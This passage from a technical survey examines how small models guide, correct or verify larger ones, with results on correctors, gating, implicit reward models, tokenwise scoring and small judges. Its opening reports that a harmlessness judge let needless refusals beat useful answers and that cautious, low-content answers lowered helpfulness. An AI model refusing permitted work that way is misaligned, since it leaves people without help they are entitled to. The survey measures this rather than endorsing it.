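Refusals need a separate test too. The harmlessness judge compared only how harmful the two answers were, so a needless refusal could beat a useful and safe answer. There is some evidence that Aligner reduced refusals, since GPT-4 often refused without explanation and the corrector added information. But when Ji and colleagues used the 7B corrector's answers to train Alpaca-7B with two preference-based methods, helpfulness fell by 39% and 51%. They attribute such drops to cautious answers with little content. Training Alpaca-7B to imitate the same answers raised helpfulness by 14%, so the caution probably came more from the training method than from the edits.

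### Copying by default

The simplest way to avoid damage is to have the corrector copy the original answer by default. Aligner is first trained to copy for this purpose. Ji and colleagues tried using 2% to 50% of the data for this initial training and found that it improved the final results, but they say the best amount is hard to determine.

A rule can enforce the same default. In one of Zhang's tests, OLMo-3-7B kept its first answer unless its second pass clearly called for a change. It kept 1,301 of 1,319 answers to GSM8K problems and damaged none, but it also repaired none of the 786 wrong ones. A low damage rate is therefore of little use unless the repair rate stays reasonably high.

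### Editing only when it is likely to help

Another option is to predict whether an edit will help before making it. Zhang trained classifiers, or gates, on features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence and whether the answer was in the right format. The gate triggers a revision only when its prediction passes a threshold. Corr2Cause, in the table, tests whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations.

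| Model and test | Never revise | Always revise | Use the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

With Qwen2.5-7B, the gate turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, revising every answer did nearly as well as using the gate. In the two Corr2Cause cases, the gate blocked useful revisions, and for Qwen3-Coder it eliminated the entire gain of 27.6 points. Even when Zhang chose among the three policies separately for each model and test, the chosen policy did worse than never revising in 10 of 82 cases.

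The successes may also be somewhat overstated, because Zhang couldn't confirm for every model that the questions used to set the gate were separate from those used to test it. Low confidence is an imperfect reason to revise, because a model that is unsure of a wrong answer may still be unable to fix it.

### Checking the edit

A system can also produce the edit first and then use a verifier to choose between the original and edited answers. This takes more computation than a gate, but the verifier can compare both answers. It needs to accept repairs more often than damaging edits. With a target at 90% accuracy, the earlier corrector produces 3 repairs and 4.5 damaged answers per 100 questions, a net loss of 1.5 points. A verifier that accepts 90% of the repairs and 20% of the damaging edits turns that loss into a gain of 1.8 points. One that accepts 60% of each only reduces the loss to 0.9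 points.

In *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2024) found evidence for this difference. They trained models of up to 13B parameters to criticise and revise their own solutions, and used a verifier to decide when to revise. The gains were notable with a GPT-4-based verifier but limited when a small model verified its own work. However, a strong verifier weakens the case for using a small corrector, because the developer then has to run another large model.

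Knowing exactly which answers are wrong doesn't guarantee that a model can fix them. In the GPT-4 results that Reitich reanalysed, a second procedure used the answer key to revise only wrong answers. The score rose from 191 to 195 out of 200, so GPT-4 fixed four of its nine errors and introduced no new ones.

### Analysing the answer before rewriting it

Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *DICE* that earlier small correctors often spoil good answers because they don't analyse them enough. To try to prevent this, their corrector writes an analysis of the larger model's solution before giving the final answer. In their tests, Qwen2.5-72B solves a problem in ordinary prose and the corrector rewrites the solution in a strict XML format. They trained the corrector on analyses that had led to correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and formatting.

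The table compares it with Aligner-style correctors trained for the same task and with small models tuned to answer alone. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and an answer in the wrong format counts as wrong.

| | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH, 0.5B | MATH, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 25.6 | 46.4 | 12.4 | 25.8 |
| Aligner-style corrector | 46.2 | 51.0 | 48.6 | 38.6 |
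| DICE | 95.2 | 95.6 | 79.0 | 79.8 |

The Aligner-style correctors used the right format at least 96% of the time, so most of their failures were wrong answers. A 0.5B model solved only about a quarter of the GSM8K problems alone, but the DICE corrector of that size reached 95.2%, so nearly all of the large model's solutions were very likely right. If so, the 0.5B Aligner-style corrector damaged roughly half of the right answers. Larger correctors weren't reliably better, as the 1.5B version did worse than the 0.5B one on MATH.

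DICE differs from the Aligner-style correctors in both its reinforcement learning and its written analysis, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. CoBB, an older method that trains a small corrector on pairs of good and bad reasoning, scored 94.2% on GSM8K with a 0.5B model, so DICE's exact method isn't essential. The task also suits a small corrector unusually well, because the corrector mostly has to find the large model's answer and copy it into a new format, which is much easier than judging whether that answer is right.

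## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and mismatched models

Researchers usually train and test a guide on similar text. But a developer may have to use it on other kinds of questions, or keep using it after a newer target model replaces the old one. These changes can create four kinds of mismatch, which often occur together.

| Mismatch | Why it can mislead the small model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
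| New tasks or topics | Features that marked good answers in training may mean little elsewhere | Isolated for summaries |
| Text by a stronger, unseen model | Its wording and mistakes differ from those in the training text | Isolated in one small test |
| Unfinished answers | Training on complete answers doesn't settle the scores of unfinished ones | Isolated, but the effect is small and uncertain |
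| Different knowledge or vocabulary | The small model's correction may not fit the target's errors | Harm reported, cause less certain |

### New tasks and topics

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a common way of tuning the small models in these pairs but left open how well models tuned this way handle unfamiliar inputs. Early results suggested that they did about as well as models tuned with a separate reward model.

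Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested the implicit rewards directly in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained implicit and explicit guides from the same three models, of 2B and 7B parameters, each on one of three sets of human or GPT-4 preferences. They measured how often each guide ranked the better of two answers first, where guessing would score 50%.

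Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit guides scored 76.7% on new examples from their own dataset and 63.5% on five other datasets. The explicit guides scored 76.6% and 66.3%. Both kinds scored at least 10 points lower on the other datasets, while the difference between the two kinds was at most about 3 points.

Some of that fall may occur only because the other datasets are harder to predict. Comparing guides on the same test avoids this problem, and the table does this for the 2B model, with the implicit guide's accuracy first and the explicit guide's second. UltraFeedback contains instructions with GPT-4's preferences, HH contains conversations with human preferences, and Arena contains people's choices between two chatbots.

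| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.2 / 77.7 | 56.8 / 58.0 | 71.1 / 74.4 |
| HH | 60.1 / 63.9 | 70.8 / 70.4 | 62.6 / 67.4 |
| Arena | 67.0 / 66.2 | 52.4 / 54.2 | 72.9 / 74.1 |

Guides' accuracy on unfamiliar datasets varies widely. The guides trained on Arena hardly beat guessing on HH, but the explicit guide trained on UltraFeedback did as well on Arena as the one trained on Arena itself. The datasets also use different judges, so a guide may predict GPT-4's preferences well but people's preferences poorly.

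Lin and colleagues varied only the topic by training 2B guides on summaries of Reddit posts and testing them on summaries of news articles. The same people had labelled both sets. The implicit guide was again less accurate than the explicit one. Yu and colleagues' results on held-out difficulty levels in mathematical searches also suggest that unfamiliar problems hurt performance, although the generator had not been trained on those levels either.

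### Text from a model the guide has never seen

A guide for a stronger target model needs to judge that model's writing. Lin and colleagues tested this by having two versions of Llama-3 8B write new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs, and 2B guides trained on the original answers ranked them. The implicit guide did worse than the explicit one here too. However, two answers from one model are probably closer in quality than two from different models, so they might be harder to rank even in a familiar style.

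The difference affected a later experiment, in which Gemma 2B wrote eight answers to each new prompt. A guide picked the best and worst answers, and the researchers tuned the model on these pairs. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit guide, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. This experiment used the guide for training rather than for steering during generation, but picking the best of eight answers requires the same judgment as best-of-N.

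In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their dependence on particular words. They trained both kinds of guide from the same starting model, with the same data and objective, so the guides differed only in how they computed the score. An explicit guide computes its score from the model's internal representation of the text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. An implicit guide adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens.

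In the simplest experiment, researchers trained four models of 1B to 1.5B parameters to prefer answers that agree with a statement. The training answers used four wordings of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The test used new wordings, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The explicit guides ranked every pair correctly. The implicit guides preferred the disagreeing answer in almost every pair and ranked only 2% correctly, far worse than guessing.

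This invented example shows how the reversal can happen. The first two rows below give word probabilities in an answer that is about to agree, and the last two give them in one that is about to disagree. The implicit reward uses a β of 1.

| Next word | Before tuning | After tuning | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 50% | 80% | +0.47 |
| certainly | 20% | 8% | −0.92 |
| no | 50% | 20% | −0.92 |
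| nope | 20% | 32% | +0.47 |

Tuning the guide to agree makes "yes" more likely, which leaves less probability for "certainly". It also makes "no" less likely, which leaves more for "nope". The guide therefore scores "nope" above "certainly". If a developer added these changes to a target model's logits, the target's answer could change from "no" to "nope", which means the same thing.

Razin and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case where training changes only the model's last layer and every answer is a single token, an implicit guide does no better than chance on tokens absent from its training data. An explicit guide can still succeed if the internal representations separate good answers from bad ones.

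The experiment is an extreme case because eight stock phrases are easy to memorise. Thousands of varied training answers would probably have included "certainly" as well. The next table comes from a more realistic test. The researchers trained guides from six models of 1B to 8B parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase or translate the test answers.

| Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
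|---|---|---|
| New UltraFeedback answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| The same answers, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| The same answers in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| The same answers in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 |

The implicit guides were less accurate than the explicit ones on every version of the chat answers, but rewording didn't clearly hurt them more. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points, and translation lowered it about three times as much for the explicit guides as for the implicit ones. Razin and colleagues argue that even the ordinary test answers use new wording, which would explain why the implicit guides started 10 points behind. That is plausible, but then the chat results can't show whether the implicit guides are more sensitive to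 wording or just worse at judging chat.

The mathematics results are clearer. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit guides both scored about 97% on new pairs from the same collection. On mathematics from RewardBench, the explicit guides scored 98.8% and the implicit guides 51.5%. The researchers treat the switch from RewardMATH to RewardBench as a change in wording, though the two collections may differ in other ways. On chat answers, both kinds of guide scored slightly below 50%, so neither had learned anything useful about chat from mathematics.

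The last three rows of the table partly contradict the earlier finding that implicit rewards generalise worse, because implicit guides trained on chat did better than explicit ones on code and on one of the two mathematics sets. Lin and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench's reasoning problems with a 2B model trained on UltraFeedback, where the explicit guide scored 83.0 and the implicit one 71.7. When the training set was Arena, the implicit guide scored 73.6 and the explicit one 62.0.

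The amount of training data may explain part of this disagreement, since Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples and Razin and colleagues used 2,000. An implicit guide that learns word by word may need more examples before it matches an explicit guide on familiar text. Neither kind is reliably better on a new subject, so a developer would need to test both on that subject.

### Recognising answers the guide can't write

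Razin and colleagues also test whether implicit rewards are poor for a different reason, that the tuned model in an implicit guide can recognise only the correct answers it is able to write. This model can both write and score answers, and training it to score correct answers highly also makes it more likely to write them. If this explanation were right, a weak guide would be little use on problems beyond its own ability.

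They prove that this limit doesn't exist in principle. Tuning can make every correct answer score at least δ higher than every wrong one while multiplying the probability of writing a correct answer by at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that factor is 3 and the untuned model is right once in a million attempts, the tuned model might be right three times in a million and still rank every pair correctly.

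In the matching experiment, a 1B model learned to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit guide ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit guide, but it wrote no valid routes. The task may have been fairly easy, because with ten points and the paper's density of links, a random wrong route would use about six links that don't exist. The guide has to detect only one of them, which is much easier than finding one subtle mistake in a long proof.

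### Unfinished answers

Methods that steer at every token often use a scorer trained only on complete answers. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such training can leave the scores of unfinished answers arbitrary. For example, a scorer could score every complete answer correctly but give every unfinished answer zero, so the target model would get no guidance until the last token.

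The theorem shows that such a scorer is possible, but doesn't show that training produces one. It also applies less directly to a pair of small language models. A language model's probability for an opening is the sum of its probabilities for all the answers that begin that way, so the correct implicit reward for every complete answer would determine the reward for every opening. But training covers only a tiny share of possible answers, so the scores for openings can be wrong.

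As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues cut labelled answers short and train the scorer on the openings. Each opening gets the label of its full answer, so the opening of a preferred answer counts as better than the opening of a rejected one. With unlimited data, the scorer would learn how likely an answer with one opening is to beat an answer with another. But it would learn this from answers written by other models or people, so it can still undervalue an opening that the target model would finish unusually well.

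The table compares this scorer with the one in ARGS, which learns only from complete answers. It shows the average reward over 100 prompts, measured by a separate reward model, with the target model in brackets. Scores are comparable only within a column. The methods in both token-scoring rows always choose the highest-scoring token.

| | Summaries (GPT-2 Large) | Dialogue (Llama-2 7B) | Instructions (Zephyr 7B) |
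|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Scorer trained on complete answers | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Scorer trained on openings | 2.06 | −0.97 | 0.21 |
| Best of ten complete answers | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

The scorer trained on complete answers beat having no guide on average in all three tests, so its scores for openings were probably not arbitrary. Some of the gain could come from how tokens were chosen, because the guided model always took the top token while the unguided model sampled at random. In a translation test where the unguided model also took the top token, the scorer trained on complete answers lowered quality from 31.7 to 29.4, and the one trained on openings raised it to 33.2. Both changes are smaller than the standard errors of about 3.5.

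Training on openings helped in two of the three tests in the table, but neither gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. For summaries, the scorer also started from an existing reward model and received an extra round of training, so the gain may not come entirely from seeing openings. When the researchers used fewer openings in that round, the average reward for a random-sampling version of the method fell from 2.36 to 1.64.

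Judging complete answers worked much better with the two 7B targets, where the scorer was far smaller than the target. Best-of-ten also did better in GPT-4's evaluations, beating the random-sampling version in 53% of dialogue comparisons and 52% of instruction comparisons, with the rest split between losses and ties. However, Rashid and colleagues estimate that, for the Llama-2 target, best-of-ten adds 900% to the computation needed for one answer, while token scoring adds 47%. A fair comparison using equal computation would limit best-of-ten to one or two answers.

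### Different knowledge and vocabularies

Steering with a logit offset applies the small model's correction to the target, which may need a different correction if the two models learned different things in pretraining. *Improving Proxy Transfer via Intermediate Proxy Tuning* reports that when the models' knowledge differs greatly, steering can do worse than using either the target or the tuned small model alone.

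Two models that are each correct can give a wrong answer when combined. Suppose an article is about business, but the untuned small model overuses the "business" label and scores it 3 logits above "sport". Tuning reduces this lead to 0.5, so the small model still labels the article correctly. The larger target model never had the bias and scores "business" 2 logits above "sport". Adding the small model's change of −2.5 puts "business" 0.5 logits below "sport", so the steered model chooses "sport".

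The paper's remedy uses an intermediate model to guide the small model's tuning, so the developer doesn't need the target model during training. Across language modelling, topic classification and question answering, this improved accuracy by up to 5% and perplexity by up to 6 points over the ordinary offset. The ordinary offset can do worse than no steering, so a 5% gain could mean that steering now helps or only that it does less harm.

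*CPT* (2024) attributes poor corrections to a related inconsistency. Developers tune the small model alone but use it in combination with the target, so tuning may not find the best correction for the combination. The paper's method, Consistent Proxy Tuning, includes the target's predictions during tuning. In the topic example, this would push the small model toward a smaller correction. The method requires repeated access to the target during training, and a correction fitted to one target may work less well with another.

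Xie and colleagues argue that target models differ in how far a guide can steer them, and that the best target depends on the user's goals. They therefore build a new target for each balance of goals by averaging the weights of tuned models. A developer who has to leave the target frozen can't do this.

A difference in knowledge can also help, as when Liu and colleagues used a small model to give GPT-3.5 recent news. The effect seems to depend on whether the small model's training covers gaps in the target's knowledge or corrects errors the target doesn't make. To isolate this effect, researchers could pretrain two small models of the same size on different text, tune them on the same task and use each to steer the same target.

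Different vocabularies add another source of error. Suppose the target has a single token for "unhappy", while the small model splits it into "un" and "happy". The small model's score for "un" reflects every word that starts that way, so it doesn't give an exact score for "unhappy". Zhang and colleagues mapped tokens by spelling and showed that steering across vocabularies can work. But switching to another model family changes the pretraining text as well as the vocabulary, so such tests don't show how much the mapping itself reduces accuracy.

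*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) prompts the target to write out its knowledge and reasoning, and trains the small model to adapt this text to the task. It doesn't combine token scores, so the two models don't need a shared vocabulary and the developer doesn't need the target's probabilities. But the small model has to interpret the target's reasoning correctly, as a corrector does.

### Correctors on unfamiliar models and topics

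Reusing a corrector can create the first two mismatches, but the corrector experiments described earlier don't isolate either one. Vernikos and colleagues trained a corrector on PaLM-62B's drafts, and it helped the 8B model but slightly harmed the 540B model. Both models' drafts were unfamiliar to the corrector, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the loss. The 540B model's higher starting score is a likelier cause.

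Training a second corrector on the 540B model's drafts would help separate these causes. If it also lowered the 540B model's score, the small model's limited ability would be the likelier cause. If it raised the score, the original corrector probably failed because the drafts were unlike those it was trained on.

The evidence on unfamiliar topics is also indirect. Ji and colleagues' corrector had no specialised training in mathematics, where its tendency to copy answers when uncertain may have prevented damage. This protection works only if the corrector is uncertain when it should be, and a change in the overall score doesn't reveal whether it is. A better test would leave one topic out of a corrector's training, keep the target model the same, and compare the damage rate on that topic with the rate for a corrector trained on it.

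## Does the small model's judgment limit the result? Studies that vary the strength of each model

Unfamiliar text can weaken a guide's judgment, but even on familiar text a small guide usually has less knowledge than the model it steers. This could limit the result in two ways. The steered answer might be no better than the answers the guide would write itself, which would make it pointless to steer a strong model with a weak one. Or steering might use only the differences between answers that the guide can recognise, which would still allow large gains, provided the guide judges answers better than it writes them.

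### A weak writer can improve a strong one

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested weak-to-strong search on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own, and the scores are length-corrected win rates. The guides were two pairs of existing 7B models. On its own, the tuned Zephyr model had a win rate of 13.2%, and the tuned Tulu model 9.5%. The targets were chat models that already followed instructions well, so guidance couldn't raise their scores much just by teaching them the format.

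| Target and guide | Target alone | Logit offset | Best-of-N | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Zephyr | 10.1 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Tulu | 10.1 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, Zephyr | 16.2 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 19.1 |
| Llama-2-70B, Tulu | 16.2 | 16.6 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, Zephyr | 22.9 | – | 25.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu | 22.9 | – | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, Zephyr | 34.4 | – | 36.6 | 37.9 |
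| Llama-3-70B, Tulu | 34.4 | – | 36.0 | 39.1 |

The offset has no score with Llama 3 because those models use a different vocabulary. N was 16 for the smaller targets and 4 for the 70B ones.

The search improved every target with both guides. Llama-3-70B already beat both guides before steering, so the important result is that they still improved it. Zephyr, whose own win rate was 13.2%, raised Llama-3-70B's from 34.4% to 37.9%. Tulu wrote worse answers than Zephyr but raised it to 39.1%. The difference between the two guides could be chance, because each win rate has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, but there is no sign that the guide's own win rate limits the result.

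The other methods were less reliable. The Zephyr offset lowered both Llama-2 models' scores, even at the best of four strengths, and best-of-16 with the Tulu guide lowered Llama-3-8B's score. These losses are also small enough to be due to chance. Best-of-N with the Zephyr guide raised every target's score, and the result beat the guide's own score for every target except Llama-2-7B. This doesn't fit Zhou and colleagues' claim that the offset and best-of-N mainly produce results between those of the weak and strong models.

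They also scored the answers with two reward models and report that the search was best on every measure, but their table shows an exception. With the Tulu guide and Llama-2-70B, both reward models scored the logit offset higher. GPT-4 Turbo rated the best-of-16 answers from Llama-3-8B slightly below the unguided ones, while both reward models rated them higher, so the ranking of methods depends partly on the judge.

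Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Zhou and colleagues ran a beam search on Llama-3-70B using only its own probabilities, its length-corrected win rate rose by just 0.5 points. However, beam search favors more probable answers, which aren't necessarily better, so a comparison with other unguided methods that use the same amount of computation is still needed.

A bigger limitation is that a model judged the answers, and it judged preference rather than correctness. A guide may predict which answers GPT-4 Turbo will rate highly without being able to tell whether they are true. Zhou and colleagues leave open whether their search helps on tasks with a correct answer. The older coding tests give some reason to doubt it, because steered models often did no better than their small guide, but those tests used logit offsets rather than search.

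### How much judgment a gain requires

A guide can be useful even if its judgment is only slightly better than chance. Suppose the target model writes two answers and the guide picks one. Each answer is good with probability p. When exactly one of them is good, the guide picks it with probability q. The improvement over a single answer is then

$$\text{gain} = p(1-p)(2q-1)$$

If p is 34.4%, a guide needs a q of only about 58% to raise the result to 37.9%, so a gain of that size requires little judgment. The 58% isn't an estimate of Zephyr's accuracy, because the search makes many such choices in each answer. At a q of 50% the guide doesn't change the result, and below that it lowers it.

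The formula includes the target's ability to write good answers, but not the guide's. If nearly all of the target's answers are good, or nearly all are bad, the guide rarely has both kinds to choose between.

### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives how far sampling can go when a verifier accepts or rejects each answer. Let p be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the share of correct answers the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers it accepts. Out of all samples, a fraction τp are correct and accepted, and a fraction f(1 − p) are wrong and accepted. The precision ceiling is the correct share of everything accepted:

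$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

If a system draws N samples and submits a random one from those accepted, its chance of success is

$$\text{ceiling}\times\big[1-(1-s)^N\big],\qquad s=\tau p+f(1-p)$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. More sampling raises this chance but doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct, so the success rate levels off.

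If a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the target model is right 30% of the time, the system's accuracy can reach at most 66%. On a harder problem, where the target model is right 5% of the time, the limit is 19%. With 64 sampled answers to the harder problem, there is a 96% chance that at least one is correct, but the system still submits a wrong answer about four times out of five.

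Writing the ceiling as odds separates the two models' contributions:

$$\frac{\text{ceiling}}{1-\text{ceiling}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\tau}{f}$$

The target model determines the first factor, and the verifier determines the second. In the example, the verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5, however many samples the system draws. To reach a 90% ceiling on the harder problem while accepting 90% of correct answers, it would have to accept only about 0.5% of wrong ones. The verifier's judgment limits the result in this way, but a better target model raises the ceiling even if the verifier stays the same.

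The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average success rate can give misleading results. On average, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. Iyengar finds that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If it solved one of these once in 1,000 attempts, the verifier in the example would have a ceiling below 0.5%.

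With very few samples, rejecting correct answers also lowers the success rate. Iyengar shows this with a coding agent and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent resolved 32.5% of them. When an attempt counted only if a verifier scored it at least 0.5, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt to use instead.

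### Picking the highest score

The limit is different for the many guides that rank answers instead of accepting or rejecting them. As N grows, the selected answer's score gets closer to the top of the scale, so the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those with the highest scores. That share can be above or below the precision ceiling.

An invented example shows how the two selection rules can give different results. The target is right 30% of the time. The guide scores 10% of correct answers high, 80% medium and 10% low. It scores 5% of wrong answers high, 15% medium and 80% low. If the system accepts high and medium scores, it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, the same as the earlier verifier. The table compares picking a random accepted answer with picking one that has the top score.

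| Samples | At least one correct | Random accepted answer | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 58% | 56% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 66% | 54% |
| 64 | 100% | 66% | 46% |

Only 46% of the highest-scoring answers are correct, compared with 70% of those with medium scores. The top-score rule's accuracy therefore peaks at about 59% with seven samples and then declines. The rare flaw that makes best-of-N fail has the same effect. If the highest scores were more reliable than the medium ones, the top-score rule would end above 66% accuracy.

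In practice, choosing the attempt with the highest score sometimes works better than using an acceptance threshold. On SWE-Bench Verified with 16 attempts, it resolved 4.4 percentage points more issues than the best of three thresholds.

### Stronger targets make fewer but more convincing mistakes

Studies that vary the target's strength suggest that f changes with the target, although two of them measure false acceptances in different ways. A developer who measures f for a guide with one target may therefore not be able to reuse that measurement for another.

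Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far resampling can raise accuracy on coding problems. With most of their models, they generated at least 200 solutions per HumanEval problem. They kept the solutions that passed HumanEval's original, limited tests, then ran the much more thorough HumanEval+ tests on them. Among the solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the HumanEval+ tests. For some models, the share of these solutions that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so resampling couldn't bring those models up to that accuracy, however many solutions they generated. Results on MBPP, a second set of Python problems, were similar.

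Stroebl and colleagues also found that when a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is at most five for all four models tested. Easy problems usually produce an accepted solution quickly, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. In their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B, an attempt succeeds 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests pass a quarter of wrong programs. As a result, at most 96% of accepted programs are correct for easy problems and 37% for hard ones.

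Iyengar measured how often wrong solutions pass. On HumanEval, this rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication of the earlier study, but that study measured how often passing solutions are wrong, which fell as ability rose. Both results can be true because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes, even though they are harder to catch. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, and their wrong programs pass at 1.5% and 31%. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

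Language models acting as verifiers have the same difficulty. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and fourteen open models with 2B to 72B parameters, each as both a writer and a verifier. The verifier reasoned about a solution and then gave a verdict. As the writers became stronger, verifiers caught a much smaller share of their errors and accepted only a slightly larger share of their correct answers.

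Verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong ones had no clear relationship with difficulty. This makes it less likely that strong models' errors are harder to catch because these models tend to fail on harder problems, rather than because of the quality of their writing.

Iyengar offers a simpler explanation for guides that give scores. The ones he tested apparently scored all of the larger model's answers higher, right or wrong. He compared 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, written by Llama 3.1 models with 8B and 70B parameters. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the reward models passed the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger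 model's wrong answers more often, which is about what chance would produce.

Such a shift doesn't necessarily affect best-of-N, which compares only answers from the same target, but it does affect a system with a fixed threshold. Developers can correct for the shift by recalibrating the threshold for each new target, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust. The experiment covers only two writer models from one family, and counting reward models shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

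A rise in f would shrink a strong target's advantage but not necessarily reverse it. In the earlier example, the target was right 30% of the time, the verifier accepted 20% of its wrong answers, and the ceiling was 66%. If a stronger target is right 60% of the time but the verifier accepts 50% of its wrong answers, the ceiling rises only to 73%, so the stronger model's lead falls from 30 points without the verifier to 7 points with it. *Variation in Verification* found a similar reduction with the 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models, where the gap shrank by 75.7% when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

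### Changing the size of the judge

The most direct test of small judges on large targets is JETTS, a benchmark from *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It pairs ten judges of 7B to 70B parameters with eight target models of 6.7B to 72B. The judges are language models tuned to compare or rate answers in words. In the main test, a judge picks one of ten answers from the target, nine sampled randomly and one decoded greedily.

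The table shows how much of the possible gain over the greedy answer each judge achieved. A score of 100% would mean perfect selection. The search column covers mathematics and code, and the first column also includes instruction following.

| Judge or scorer | Picking one of ten answers | Step-by-step search |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 8B | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 17.1% | 13.8% |
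| Skywork-Critic 8B | 3.9% | 4.6% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 17.7% | 13.2% |
| Best reward model | 11.3% | – |
| 7B step scorer for mathematics | – | 19.5% |
| Random choice | −19.3% | −13.9% |

The larger judges were clearly better, but even they achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Much of this difference is not visible on the standard tests for judges. On RewardBench, for example, the 8B Skywork model scores only 4 points lower than the 70B one. RewardBench compares answers from different models, so a judge can often tell them apart by style, whereas in JETTS all ten answers come from the same target, as in best-of-N.

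Judges about a tenth of the target's size improved instruction following on average but made mathematics results worse. For code, judges lowered results on average at every size ratio. The gain in instruction following agrees with the AlpacaEval results, where 7B guides improved larger models on open-ended instructions.

Every judge in the table beat random choice, so a negative result doesn't mean that a small judge can't tell right from wrong. The greedy answer is often better than a random sample, and a judge that chose at random would lose 19.3% of the possible gain. In mathematics, the small judges' choices often weren't good enough to make up for passing over the greedy answer. No judge reliably beat a simple majority vote, and only the two 70B judges in the table improved on it substantially, mainly for weaker targets.

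The experiment doesn't fully separate the judge's size from the target's ability. A ratio of a tenth requires a very large target, which makes fewer mistakes, though they may be more convincing. In step-by-step search, a 7B scorer trained to evaluate mathematical steps gave the best result, beating the 70B judges, so specialised training may allow a small guide to steer a much larger model even in mathematics.

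*Variation in Verification* suggests that the benefit of a larger verifier depends on the difficulty of the problem and the strength of the writer. On problems of medium difficulty, models that solved more problems themselves were also better verifiers, roughly in proportion. On easy problems, a verifier's own ability made little difference, and on hard ones, the relationship was nonlinear, with a threshold. With strong writers, and on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than Qwen2.5-7B as a verifier, but only because neither helped much, so replacing a small guide with a large one won't necessarily remove the limit.

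### When the small model gives advice

A judge can also explain what is wrong with an answer and let the target revise it. The target may be able to fix a mistake that the small model can only point out, so in principle the small model's weaker writing need not limit the result. JETTS tested this approach with six judges of 7B to 70B parameters. The target started from its greedy answer and could revise it up to nine times, and the judge then picked the best version.

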